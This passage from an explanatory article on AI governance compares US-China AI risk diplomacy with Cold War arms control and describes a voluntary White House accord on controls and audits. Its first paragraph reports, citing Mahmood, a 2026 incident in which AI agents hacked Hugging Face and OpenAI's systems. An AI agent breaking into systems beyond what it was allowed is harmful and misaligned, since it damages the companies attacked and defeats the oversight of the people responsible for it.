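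Among the smaller warnings, Mahmood lists an incident in 2026 in which AI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems, after which the heads of several leading companies called for slower development. On 29 September, companies signed an accord at the White House that proposes internal controls and outside audits but does not legally bind them to act. This response was quick by the standards of arms control, but it fell far short of a halt.

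It is also unclear whether the American and Chinese governments fear the same thing. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union could each see that the other feared the same war. China's spy chief has warned that AI threatens the Communist Party's rule, according to Mahmood, and Lewis thinks Beijing believes it can manage the risk without pausing. An American president worried about losing control of AI and a Chinese leader worried about the Party's rule could both want limits on AI and still disagree about what to forbid.
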